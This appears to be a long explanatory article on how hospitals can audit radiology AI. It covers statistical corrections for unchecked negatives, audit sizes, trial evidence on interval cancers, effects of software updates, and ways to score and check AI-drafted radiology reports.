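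Most departments have one clinician and one AI, which allows more shared errors. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers missed 45 cancers. The first reader had also missed 32 of these, and the AI had flagged the other 13, so reviewing disagreements would have revealed only those 13.

*Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* shows the same limit on a much larger scale. Radiologists had cleared the mammograms of 1,812 women who were later diagnosed with cancer before their next screening. The 10% of mammograms that the AI scored highest included those of only 38% of these women. Reviewing every mammogram in that 10% that radiologists had cleared would have meant rereading tens of thousands of images, and would still have left out 1,120 of the 1,812 women.

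Even careful evaluations can leave out cases in which the AI and clinicians agree. *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology annual scientific meeting* (2024) describes a breast screening service in Birmingham, England, that ran an AI for eight months without showing its answers to the radiologists. The service reviewed the cases in which the AI and the radiologists disagreed and those that both called positive, but not those that both called negative.

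### Correcting for partial verification

Suppose a department handles 10,000 cases. The AI, the clinician or both flag 1,000 of them as positive, and further tests confirm that 400 of those patients are ill. The department then picks 300 of the 9,000 unflagged cases at random, checks them thoroughly and finds 3 ill patients.

| | Cases | Checked | Ill among those checked | Estimated ill in total |
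|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 1,000 | 400 | 400 |
| Not flagged | 9,000 | 300 | 3 | 90 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,300 | 403 | 490 |

The audit found 3 missed patients, but it checked only one in thirty of the unflagged cases, so each of them represents about 30. The department therefore probably missed about 90 patients in all, which puts sensitivity at 400 out of 490, or about 82%. Without the audit, the department would know of no missed patients, and sensitivity would seem to be 100%. Counting only the 3 patients found, without scaling up, would give 400 out of 403, or 99%.

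Specificity needs the same correction. The department checked 897 healthy patients, and 297 of them were unflagged, which gives a specificity of 33%. Scaling up to all 10,000 cases gives 8,910 unflagged patients out of 9,510 healthy ones, or a specificity of about 94%.

This calculation is the Begg-Greenes correction. De Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2011), in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, explain that it takes the share of ill patients among those who had the confirmatory test, separately for positive and negative results, and applies each share to the patients with the same result who did not have the confirmatory test. It assumes that only the result being evaluated influenced who had the confirmatory test, so that the choice among patients with the same result was as good as random.

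This assumption is usually false in ordinary care. If doctors had instead chosen 300 unflagged patients who still worried them, they might have found 12 who were ill. The correction would then give an estimate of 360 missed patients and a sensitivity of 53%, although the department had missed only 90. Choosing the audit cases at random ensures that the assumption holds.

If patients decline the test, those tested may no longer be a random sample. In a prostate cancer study that de Groot and colleagues cite, 54 of the 145 men who qualified for a biopsy did not have one, for unknown reasons. When testing depends on other recorded facts, such as symptoms or age, researchers can use multiple imputation. This method fills in each missing diagnosis several times, using all the information about the patient and similar patients, and the variation between the versions shows how uncertain the result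 is. The method fails if doctors chose whom to test because of something that nobody recorded, and researchers cannot tell from the data whether they did.

An audit also needs a check that is suitable for people who appear healthy. Surgeons cannot biopsy a tumour that no scan has located, and follow-up, the usual substitute, can miss disease. In one study, patients who could fully straighten an injured elbow were supposed to get a telephone call after 7 to 10 days instead of an X-ray, but 181 were X-rayed by mistake. De Groot and colleagues used those X-rays to correct the study's estimates and found that negative results on the elbow test were less reliable than reported, falling short of the 97% needed to rule out a fracture safely.

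Some evaluations of AI make no correction for unchecked cases. For *Independent Evaluation of a Commercial AI Software for Incidental Findings*, radiologists at a London hospital trust checked 93 chest scans in which a program had found a blood clot in the lungs and 107 randomly chosen scans in which it had not. To calculate accuracy for all 5,042 scans, the researchers assumed that every unchecked negative was correct. But even if the 107 had contained no clots, up to about 137 of the program's 4,949 negative scans could have contained one, which is more than the 93 it flagged. That many missed clots may be unlikely on medical grounds, but the audit was too small to rule them out.

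### How many negatives to audit

The estimate of 90 missed patients depends on three cases. The 95% confidence interval for 3 out of 300 runs from 0.2% to 2.9%, so the department may have missed between about 19 and 260 patients. Sensitivity could be anywhere from 61% to just over 95%.

Even if the audit had found no missed patients, there could still have been up to about 90 among the 9,000. When an audit of *n* cases finds no errors, the true error rate could be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, which is 1% for 300 cases. An audit ten times as large that found 30 missed patients would narrow the range for sensitivity to between about 76% and 87%.

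These intervals account only for sampling error. Auditors who reread the same images will also overlook some of the missed disease. If they notice 60% of it, the 3 patients they found would imply 5 in the sample and 150 in total, and sensitivity would be about 73%. An expert panel would reduce this problem but not eliminate it.

The Mayo laboratory decided on the size of its audit in advance. It reports about 444 negative results every six months, and experts recheck 84 of them, chosen at random, at 14 a month. If they find more than one false negative, the laboratory starts an investigation. This rule gives it 95% confidence that at least 95% of its negative results are right. Seheult and colleagues point out that a technologist can easily spot a false positive by looking at the cells the network marked, while missed leukaemia cells could be in any of the groups it labeled normal.

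That standard may suit a laboratory where many samples are positive, as 129 of 240 were in its validation study. It would be far too lenient for the department in the example, where 5% of negatives being wrong would mean 450 missed patients and a sensitivity of only 47%. A department should therefore decide how many missed patients it can tolerate, then work out what share of the negatives that represents.

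A small audit is also slow to detect moderate problems. If the Mayo laboratory missed 9 patients among its 444 negatives (2%), it would still pass its audit almost half the time. If it missed only 4, it would fail about one time in six. A single audit can give false reassurance or a false alarm, so a department should look at several periods together before drawing conclusions.

Lung cancer screening in England has a larger audit. *Ensuring radiology reporting quality across a national lung cancer screening program* (Babar, Selby and colleagues, 2026) describes a company that reports about 85% of the programme's scans, more than 40,000 a month, using AI software to look for lung nodules. The company selects 5% of the negative reports at random, balanced by site and radiologist, and sends them to other radiologists for a second reading. A panel then reviews any report that the second radiologist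 criticises. If a finding still needs action, the company tells the screening site, so the audit can also help the patients whose reports are checked.

The second radiologists see the original report, which may lead them to make the same mistake. The panel cannot correct these shared mistakes, because it sees only the reports that the second radiologists criticised. Readers who had seen neither the report nor the AI's marks would provide a stronger check.

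An audit of this size can estimate the miss rate for the whole programme but provides little information about individual radiologists. A radiologist who reads 125 scans in a quarter, the company's minimum for statistical monitoring, would have about five negative reports reread. Because only 1% to 1.5% of screened people have cancer, Babar and colleagues estimate that comparing radiologists' cancer detection rates would take several years of data. The company therefore monitors how often each radiologist refers patients for further assessment, and assumes that a rate close to the average reflects good decisions. But if all the radiologists over-relied on the same AI, the average would shift and no radiologist's rate would look unusual.

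Some departments may prefer to check the negatives that seem most likely to be wrong. The ScreenTrustMRI trial offered MRI to women with normal mammograms whom an AI rated at high risk of breast cancer. Hall (2026) reports in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* that those who had the MRI had less than a fifth of the rate of "early detection failure". This kind of check may help more patients than a random audit of the same size, but it cannot show how many cancers the department missed among the women the AI rated low-risk. A department that wants both benefits can check a larger share of the high-risk negatives, sample the others at random and scale up the results from each group separately.

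### Capture-recapture with two readers

Capture-recapture estimates the number of missed cases from the overlap between the cases two readers find. Ecologists use the same method to count fish. They catch and mark some, release them, and see what share of a second catch has marks.

Suppose reader A finds 80 ill patients and reader B finds 70, with 60 in common. B found 60 of A's 80, or 75%. If B finds 75% of all ill patients, B's 70 must come from a total of about 93. Together the readers found 90 different patients (80 + 70 − 60), so they missed about 3. In general, the estimated total is the product of the two readers' counts divided by the overlap.

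Like latent class analysis, the method assumes that the readers' errors are unrelated. If both readers use the same AI and it draws them to the same patients, the overlap might rise to 68. The estimated total would then fall to 80 × 70 ÷ 68, or about 82. The readers found 82 different patients, so by this estimate they missed almost nobody. If there are really still 93 ill patients, they missed 11, which is more than they missed without the shared AI.

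Radiologists also miss some of the same cancers when they read without AI. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 screening examinations. The first radiologist's recalls led to 616 cancer diagnoses, and a second radiologist who could not see the first one's decision added 82. If the second radiologist also found 616 in total, they had 534 in common, and capture-recapture suggests that both missed about 13 cancers. But in the Swedish trial discussed below, 1.76 of every 1,000 women who had standard double reading were diagnosed with cancer between screening rounds, which would be about 174 women among 99,013. Some of those tumours would have been invisible or absent at screening, but the capture-recapture estimate would also leave out any visible ones that both radiologists tend to miss.

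The estimate is therefore best treated as a minimum. A department can use it only if it has two readings made separately, which it may not have even if it employs two readers. In four of the five British screening services studied in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), the second reader could see the first reader's decision. An AI can serve as one of the two readers if the clinician has not seen its answer, although it may still share weaknesses with the clinician.

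### Interval cancers and the MASAI trial

Interval cancers provide evidence about negative results without an extra test for every woman. In *Recommendations for the development and use of imaging test sets*, Chalkidou, Shokraneh and colleagues (2022) advise counting them alongside the biopsy results of women whom radiologists recall. They note that this reduces but does not remove the bias from partial verification.

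The strongest evidence on how AI affects interval cancers comes from MASAI, the Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women. In the AI group, a program assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas. In the other group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. The table shows the final results, published in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

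| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers larger than 2 cm or more advanced | 38 | 48 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

These rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, based on the group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. The rate with AI was 12% lower, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance that an increase of less than 20% would be acceptable, so the trial met its goal, but it did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

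The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation, because the trial counted a cancer as missed only if doctors diagnosed it before the next screening (an interval cancer). Screening with AI found about 75 more cancers than screening without it, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the additional cancers would therefore probably not have appeared between screenings. Some might have been found at the next screening, so finding them early could still be worthwhile, and others might never have caused harm.

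The result may also depend on the setting. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, notes in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) that the trial tested one AI system with one type of mammography machine in one country. He adds that its radiologists had moderate to high experience. England began a trial in November 2026 that is due to include nearly 700,000 women, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). If the English trial also counts interval cancers, it could give a much more precise answer.

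Even a precise answer would describe only the net effect, as in any comparison of separate groups. Eleven fewer interval cancers could mean that the AI helped radiologists find 11 and caused no misses, or that it helped them find 31 and led them to overlook 20. MASAI also removed the second reader for most mammograms, so its results combine the effect of that change with the effect of the AI's marks.

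An individual interval cancer is weak evidence of a mistake, and weaker evidence of over-reliance. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the screening mammograms of 119 women with interval cancers and saw signs of cancer in only 31%. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, a study of three-dimensional mammography, reviewers classed 17% of 46 interval cancers as clear misses and 41% as truly negative. The rest showed only minimal signs. Reviewers who know that a woman had cancer can also see signs they would have overlooked in ordinary work.

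The log can narrow down the explanation. If the AI marked the tumour and the radiologist dismissed the mark, the radiologist under-relied on the AI. If the tumour was visible and the AI left it unmarked, over-reliance is possible, but the radiologist might have missed it anyway. Each radiologist also has few such cases. At the rate in MASAI's AI group, a radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms a year would have about eight interval cancers, perhaps two or three of them visible in hindsight.

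A department could test for over-reliance by hiding the AI's answer in a random half of cases and auditing the negatives from both halves. If clinicians missed disease in 1% of negative cases with the AI and 0.5% without it, the department would have to check about 4,700 negatives in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few departments could audit that many alone, so most will have to combine their own estimate of missed cases with switch rates from experiments.

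### Changes after software and scanner updates

An audit describes the AI, scanners and patients of the period it covers, so its results can quickly become outdated. Kelly and colleagues saw this in 2023 when they ran Google's mammography AI in two London screening services, without letting it influence care. They had chosen the threshold for flagging a mammogram using images from 2016. The AI flagged 11.3% of women in one service and 12.3% in the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks, the researchers raised the threshold, and the AI's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

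The scanner can also affect the AI's flag rate. In the older images that Kelly and colleagues studied, the AI flagged 10.9% of women examined on a newer mammography machine and 6.3% of those examined on an older model from the same manufacturer. A department should therefore track the flag rate separately for each scanner and software version.

The flag rate can be measured without confirmed diagnoses, but it mainly detects changes in false alarms. In the invented department, about 5% of patients are ill. If sensitivity fell by 10 percentage points, the flag rate would fall only from 10% to 9.5%. With 1,000 cases a week, chance alone can move the weekly rate up or down by almost 2 percentage points. In breast screening, where about 6 women in 1,000 have cancer, the same loss of sensitivity would lower the flag rate by 0.06 percentage points.

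Software can also flag unusual input. The Mayo laboratory compares each sample with the network's training data, and suspects a general change if at least five samples on one day deviate in the same direction. About 3% of cases triggered individual alerts, mostly in patients with many leukaemia cells or a different cancer. These alerts are helpful because the network may misclassify such samples. In the validation study, it labelled about 400,000 of the 418,567 abnormal cells from a patient with another type of lymphoma as normal. But an input check cannot detect a loss of accuracy on samples that look ordinary.

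Before installing an update, a department can run the old and new versions on the same stored images from patients whose outcomes it knows. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, using 117,709 Norwegian mammograms and two versions of Transpara, a commercial program. The table shows how many in each group received the program's highest risk score.

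| | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers that radiologists found at screening (737) | 87.1% | 93.5% |
| Interval cancers (200) | 45.0% | 44.5% |
| Healthy women whom radiologists recalled (3,071) | 25.2% | 31.4% |

The new version gave its highest score to more of the cancers that radiologists had found, but also to more of the healthy women they had wrongly recalled. It was no better at finding the cancers they had missed. In these groups, the main change was that it agreed with the radiologists more often, whether they were right or wrong. A department that judged the update by agreement with its radiologists would have overestimated the improvement.

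The averages also don't show how scores changed in individual cases. Among the interval cancers, 23 received the highest score only from the new version and 24 only from the old one. Among the cancers found at screening, 58 received it only from the new version and 11 only from the old one, including 3 that both radiologists had considered at least moderately suspicious. Radiologists who have learned which tumours the old version tends to catch may therefore trust the new one on tumours it is less likely to catch.

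A department without enough confirmed cases of its own can use a shared test set. *Monitoring AI Software Updates in Mammography* describes a British study that ran two versions of Lunit's program on 600 mammograms from a national scheme for testing radiologists. The diagnoses were already known, so the results were available at once. The two versions performed about equally well, but the study tested the program alone, so it could not show whether radiologists would respond differently to the new version's marks.

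The department should also start a new audit sample when it updates the AI. At 14 cases a month, the Mayo laboratory takes six months to check 84 negatives. If an update came halfway through, only 42 of those cases would come from the new version, and the earlier results could hide a rise in missed disease. Checking all 84 in the first weeks after the update would give an earlier warning for the same amount of work.

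## Finding errors in reports written by AI

A draft report makes many claims about one scan, so a hospital cannot count the AI's errors by counting the patients it misclassified, as it can for a program that marks a mammogram as suspicious or clear. Someone has to decide what counts as an error and which errors matter.

A draft that leaves out a collapsed lung endangers the patient, unlike one that leaves out mild wear of the spine, even though each contains one omission. Hedged findings such as "possible pneumonia" are hard to call right or wrong, so a program that described every finding as possible would never make a clear mistake. Omissions are the hardest errors to find, because someone who reads a draft without the scan can only question the findings it includes.

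### Scoring a report finding by finding

Corbière, Machado and colleagues (2026), in *RadMatch*, describe software that scores each finding separately. It uses a language model, but a radiologist could follow the same steps by hand:

1. Split the draft and a reference report, usually the one a radiologist wrote for the same scan, into single findings. Normal findings such as "no collapsed lung" count too.
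2. Match the findings that concern the same abnormality in the same organ.
3. Label each difference as an omission, an invented finding, or an error of place, severity, certainty or comparison with an earlier scan.
4. Grade each error by its importance to the patient's care.

The invented example below compares two reports on the chest X-ray of a woman with a fever. A pleural effusion is fluid around the lung.

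| Radiologist's report | AI draft | Error | Important? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia in the right lower lobe | Possible pneumonia in the left lower lobe | Place, certainty | Yes |
| Small left pleural effusion, larger than last week | Moderate left pleural effusion, unchanged | Severity, comparison | Yes |
| 9 mm nodule in the left upper lobe | (nothing) | Omission | Yes |
| Mild wear of the spine | (nothing) | Omission | No |
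| (nothing) | Old healed rib fracture | Invented finding | No |
| No collapsed lung | No collapsed lung | None | |

RadMatch counts one error per finding, however many details are wrong, so this draft has five errors, three of them important.

The matching rule affects the error count. If a scorer treated pneumonia on the left and on the right as separate findings, a mistake about the side would count as both an omission and an invented finding. RadMatch counts an abnormality that appears only in the draft as invented, but the woman may really have an old fracture that the radiologist thought too trivial to mention.

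The importance of a finding depends partly on why the patient had the scan. If a doctor ordered a CT scan to look for a clot in the lungs, RadMatch grades leaving out "no clot" as critical, because that sentence answers the doctor's question. The same sentence may be routine in the report of a patient scanned for another reason.

Simpler automatic scores miss much of this. BLEU, borrowed from machine translation, measures how many words and phrases two texts share, so changing "right" to "left" barely lowers it. Other scores check only whether two reports mention the same conditions, so they would give the invented draft credit for both the pneumonia and the effusion.

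Corbière and colleagues compared several scores with radiologists' error counts. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two measures rank the reports in the same order and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. On 200 chest X-ray reports, tau was 0.35 for BLEU, 0.63 for GREEN (an earlier score based on a language model) and 0.79 for RadMatch. Radiologists' agreement with one another was 0.81.

### Disagreement about which errors matter

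Agreement was much lower on CT scans, whose reports are longer. Corbière and colleagues had a language model write three altered versions of each of 100 reports on chest and abdominal scans, with up to seven planted errors. Four radiologists took part, and two of them compared each version with the original without knowing which errors the model had planted. In 600 readings they recorded 1,582 errors, of which 57% were invented findings, 14% were errors of certainty and 9% were omissions.

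The radiologists' agreement was 0.69 on the total number of errors in a report but only 0.40 on the number of significant errors, those that would change the patient's treatment or follow-up. If a hospital has one radiologist grade one program's drafts and a colleague grade another's, a difference in the grades may therefore come from the radiologists rather than the programs.

The researchers had intended every planted error to be significant, but the radiologists graded only 29% of them that way. They judged 71% of the invented findings insignificant, which Corbière and colleagues explain by saying that an added finding is often benign. But the same figures imply a rate of about 71% for the other errors too, so invented findings were no more likely to be insignificant, and they made up more than half of the significant errors. The mix of errors also depends on what the language model planted,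 and a program that writes reports from images may invent different things.

On these CT reports, RadMatch's agreement with the radiologists was 0.45 for significant errors, about as good as the radiologists' agreement with each other. For all errors it was 0.53, which was worse than their agreement with each other. Radiologists also reviewed RadMatch's results for 60 other pairs of reports. They confirmed 93.6% of the errors it had counted, but agreed that only 75 of the 100 it had labelled significant were significant. They saw RadMatch's answers before giving their own, so anchoring may have raised both figures.

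Published figures can overstate how closely raters agree on the importance of an error. *HalluCXR* (2026), a test of false statements about chest X-rays, grades errors from 1 to 3 and reports that an AI judge came within one grade of human reviewers in 97.1% of cases. On a three-point scale, this measure counts a disagreement only when one rater puts an error in the most trivial grade and the other puts it in the most dangerous.

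Newer language models have not clearly improved this kind of scoring. When Corbière and colleagues ran RadMatch with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, its agreement with radiologists was about the same as with much smaller open models. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (Bologna, Wilkens and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol did almost no better than the older GPT-4.1 mini. More reasoning did not reliably help either. With one scoring method, Claude Opus 4.6's agreement with experts fell from 0.45 at its low reasoning setting to 0.20 at its high one.

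Disagreement among the radiologists may partly explain why the models did not agree closely with them. But Bologna and colleagues also planted one, two or three errors in each report, so they knew the correct count. The models found most of the invented findings, but they counted too few omissions when a report had more than one. A hospital that uses scores from such models to compare report-writing programs could therefore favour one that leaves out too much.

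Corbière and colleagues found that CRIMSON, another score based on a language model, agreed with radiologists better than GREEN did on CT reports, but Bologna and colleagues found the reverse on a mixture of scans. A hospital should therefore compare any of these scores with its radiologists' judgments on its own reports before relying on it.

### Error rates in AI and human reports

An error rate for AI drafts is hard to interpret without the rate for radiologists' own reports, and few studies give both. In *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, Huang, Zhu and Ni (2026) reviewed 101 studies and judged none to be at low risk of bias. They could not combine the results on omissions and invented findings because the studies reported them too inconsistently.

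*Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared five programs with radiologists on chest X-rays from 478 patients at an emergency department in Seoul. All had a fever or breathing symptoms and had a CT scan on the same day. Three chest radiologists rated every report without knowing its source. A "serious miss" in the table is one the raters considered both unacceptable and clinically significant.

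| | Radiologists | AIRead | MedGemma | MAIRA-2 | MedVersa | Lingshu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious miss | 13.9% | 5.3% | 16.8% | 24.5% | 25.9% | 43.0% |
| Usable with minor edits at most | 74.3% | 84.5% | 71.4% | 65.6% | 63.7% | 41.1% |
| Details the X-ray could not supply | 0.1% | 0.3% | 5.4% | 17.4% | 12.3% | 11.0% |
| Clear language | 78.1% | 82.9% | 69.7% | 78.4% | 88.4% | 88.0% |
| Pleural effusions on CT that the report mentioned | 43.1% | 68.3% | 71.8% | 43.6% | 48.0% | 21.3% |

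AIRead, a commercial program, did better than the radiologists, and the four open models mostly did worse. The clarity of a report did not indicate its accuracy. Lingshu's reports were among the clearest, but raters noted a serious miss in 43% of their ratings of them.

The third row covers details such as a comparison with an earlier scan that the program never received, but not ordinary false findings. AIRead reported cloudy areas in the lungs of 65 of the 221 patients whose CT scans showed none, while the radiologists did so in 33. AIRead also found more of the real cloudy areas, reporting them in 200 of 257 patients compared with the radiologists' 156. Some of its advantage may therefore come from a lower threshold for reporting abnormalities.

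The radiologists' reports were also unusually short, with a median of 5 words, compared with 10 for AIRead and 275 for MedGemma. They may have left out things the radiologists saw. The raters could also have guessed the source of some reports from their length.

One of the study's five authors works for AIRead's maker. Lim and colleagues add that a national doctors' strike increased the radiologists' workload for part of the study. The strike cannot explain the whole gap between the radiologists and AIRead, because trainees wrote about three-quarters of the reports, mostly before the strike began. The rate of serious misses was 13.3% for these trainees and 5.6% for AIRead on the same patients. AIRead therefore outperformed mainly trainees, along with some specialists working under unusual pressure.

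In a study at the Mayo Clinic, the radiologists' reports were better than the AI's. *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested MAIRA-X, a program that Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic trained on 2.4 million chest X-ray examinations. Three of the nine participating radiologists reviewed the AI's report and the original report for each of 561 examinations, without knowing which was which.

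| | AI report | Original report |
|---|---|---|
| At least one critical error | 4.6% | 3.0% |
| At least one critical error, after senior review | 3.1% | 1.2% |
| At least one omission | 12.7% | 8.0% |
| At least one error within a sentence | 12.3% | 11.0% |
| Acceptable without changes | 79.3% | 84.6% |

The AI's main weakness was omissions. Sharma and colleagues emphasise that 97.4% of the AI's sentences were free of errors, compared with 97.7% of the radiologists', but these percentages are a poor measure of omissions.

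The reviewers often disagreed, and only one of the three had noticed more than 80% of the errors. The three most senior radiologists therefore re-examined every report in which any reviewer had seen a critical error. They dismissed many of these errors. This lowered both error rates, but the AI's rate went from 1.5 times the radiologists' rate to about 2.5 times. Their review could not add errors that all three original reviewers had missed.

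An AI's error rate should be compared only with the rate for human reports on the same patients, judged by the same reviewers. The two studies differed in their patients, definitions and usual report length, so they do not show that the Mayo radiologists make a fifth as many serious errors as those in Seoul, or that MAIRA-X, at 4.6%, is better than AIRead.

When there is no such comparison, a report that describes every patient as normal can serve as a minimum standard. Corbière and colleagues compared 13 programs that write CT reports with such a template. In 38 of 41 tests, the program made significantly more errors that were important than the template did, because it reported more false findings than true ones. One program, Merlin, reported a hysterectomy in 84% of abdominal scans, and in 86% of those in which the radiologist had described a prostate. Chest X-ray programs did better,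 and beat the template in 6 of 30 tests.

### Checking the text with a second AI

Radiologists have little time to check drafts, so a hospital might use another AI to check them. The simplest checkers read only the report, not the scan, and studies of them have found very different results.

In *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors*, Akinci D'Antonoli, Adams and colleagues (2026) made four versions of each of 256 real reports and planted one error in each version. The table shows how many of these errors each model detected.

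| Planted error | GPT-4.1 | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong place, such as the left side of the brain instead of the right | 68% | 52% |
| Impossible finding, such as "metal calcifications" in the brain | 41% | 31% |
| Contradictory diagnosis | 79% | 67% |
| Unsuitable recommendation | 78% | 66% |
| All errors | 67% | 54% |

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, tested five models on 10,000 reports from a Chinese hospital. They chose Qwen3, which did better than the newer GPT-5.4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and ran it on 95,582 reports. Two senior radiologists had found errors in 4.6% of these. Qwen3 detected 99% of the reports with errors, and 90% of the reports it flagged contained an error. At a second hospital its balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 94%.

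The two studies asked the models to find different kinds of error. Wang and colleagues counted only errors that a reader could recognise from the text, including typing mistakes and wrongly numbered conclusions. Some of the errors that Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues planted may have been undetectable from the text. For example, if a report mentions a lesion only once and puts it on the wrong side, the rest of the report may not contradict it. That does not explain why the models missed "metal calcifications", which any radiologist would recognise as nonsense.

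The instructions may also have affected the results, because Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues deliberately gave the models no examples or medical context. *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* reports that another model, DeepSeek-R1, found 84.4% of errors when its instructions included examples and 60.9% when they did not. A detection rate also means little without a false alarm rate. Every report that Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues used contained an error, so a program that flagged every report would have scored 100%.

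False alarms can be a serious problem when errors are rare. In *Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's o3 on 1,000 ordinary reports. With a single set of instructions, o3 flagged 191 reports, of which only 12 (6%) contained a real error. The researchers then added a smaller model to remove irrelevant text beforehand and a separate step in which o3 re-examined each suspected error. This version flagged 88 reports, of which 14 (16%) contained a real error. In a typical false alarm, o3 treated the description of a liver as having "normal morphology" as a contradiction because the liver contained lesions.

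Even the improved version wrongly flagged about 7.5% of the reports without a known error, compared with about 0.5% for Qwen3. The rarity of errors in Kim's reports therefore explains only part of the difference. Nobody read the reports that o3 did not flag, so the number of errors it missed is unknown.

All these studies used reports written by people, some with errors added later. A checker that is good at finding typing mistakes and contradictions may be much less useful for AI drafts, which can be fluent, consistent and wrong. The invented draft about the woman with a fever contains no contradiction, so a checker that read only the text would have no basis for flagging it. Wang and colleagues counted omissions, but only when a finding appeared in one part of the report and was missing from another, so their method could not detect that a nodule had been left out of the whole report.

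### Checkers that also use the image

Checking the image adds little when the report's text already reveals the error. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, a review, describes a program that checks whether reports mix up left and right. It was correct 97.4% of the time using the text alone and 98.3% when it also used the image. The image matters more when a report is internally consistent but does not match the scan.

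*Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (Cheng, Wen and Lu, 2026) presents a two-part checker. An image classifier scores the X-ray for nine conditions, and a small language model compares the scores with the report. If the score for an effusion is high and the report does not mention one, the checker flags a possible omission.

The researchers first tested the checker on reports with planted errors, and found that a model could score well without any information from the image. The altered wording must have revealed the errors, and other tests with planted errors may have the same flaw. The researchers therefore left the reports unchanged and paired each one with scores from other patients, only some of which agreed with the report. The checker judged 98.5% of these pairs correctly, compared with 80.5% for a program that searched for keywords and words such as "no" and "possible".

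This result shows that the language model can compare a report with a list of scores, but not that the scores are right. If the classifier misses a tumour that the AI draft also omits, the checker will find no disagreement.

Guo, Ansari and Youssef (2026), in *CheXPoT*, went further and used the software to rewrite the report. A classifier examined the X-ray, and language models then removed claims that its results did not support. In 4,145 reports by MedGemma, the share of claims that were correct rose from 19% to 47%. But the software also removed many true findings. The table gives approximate numbers of reports, calculated from the study's percentages, with radiologists' reports as the reference standard.

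| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, correctly reported (of 101) | 32 | 15 |
| Collapsed lung, falsely reported | 340 | 28 |
| Pleural effusion, correctly reported (of 444) | 196 | 99 |
| Pleural effusion, falsely reported | 920 | 160 |

The software removed over 90% of the false reports of a collapsed lung, but also more than half of the true ones. A radiologist can check a false claim against the scan, but when a true one is deleted, the report contains no claim to check. This loss isn't visible in the study's overall figures, where the share of all findings that the reports included rose from 29% to 52%, mainly because the software correctly described many more normal X-rays as normal.

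General-purpose models that examine the scan themselves are not yet reliable checkers either. In *RADAR*, Sun, Jagtiani and colleagues (2026) collected a senior radiologist's changes to trainees' reports on abdominal CT scans and added some plausible but wrong changes. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3.5 whether the scan supported each change. The models were right in 46% to 69% of cases, while always answering "yes" would have been right in 48%. The models classified the importance of the underlying error correctly in 46% to 56% of cases, while calling every error negligible would have been right in 51%.

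At this level of accuracy, a checker should flag doubtful claims for a radiologist rather than change the text. Reviewing those flags also takes time. If Guo's software had flagged claims of a collapsed lung instead of deleting them, radiologists would have had to check about 330 claims to save 17 true ones.

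## Reviewing and signing reports drafted by AI

Even if software has already checked a draft report, a radiologist still has to compare it with the scan and sign it. She starts with the draft's answer for every organ and decides which sentences to change, whereas to write a report herself she would search the image and describe what she finds.

### How a finished text changes the task

A draft can set the order in which a radiologist searches an image. If it mentions an enlarged heart and fluid around the left lung, she will probably check the heart and left lung first, and she may search the rest of the image less carefully once she has confirmed those findings.

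Fluent wording can also hide uncertainty. A program may assign a nodule a probability only slightly above 50%, yet describe it in the same confident sentence it would use for an obvious one. A mark that a program places on a mammogram often comes with a score, but a sentence conveys uncertainty only if the program adds a word such as "possible".

When a drafted report omits a finding, the reviewer has no sentence to correct. *For the record*, a review of AI-written clinical notes, suggests that omissions may be especially hard to identify.

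Radiologists edited prewritten text long before AI, using templates that describe every organ as normal. But they know nobody looked at the patient's scan to write the template, whereas "no pleural effusion" in an AI draft looks as if the AI checked the scan for an effusion and found none.

The closest evidence that prewritten text influences how people search an image comes from *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues, 2025; published in *Radiology* in 2026). Eight trainee radiologists and medical students reported on the same 35 chest X-rays three times while a camera tracked their eyes. They first typed free text, then filled in a template, and finally edited a template that an AI had already filled in. The majority opinion of six radiologists was the reference standard.

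| | Free text | Empty template | Template filled in by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the experts (kappa; 1 is perfect) | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Time per X-ray | 88 s | 37 s | 25 s |
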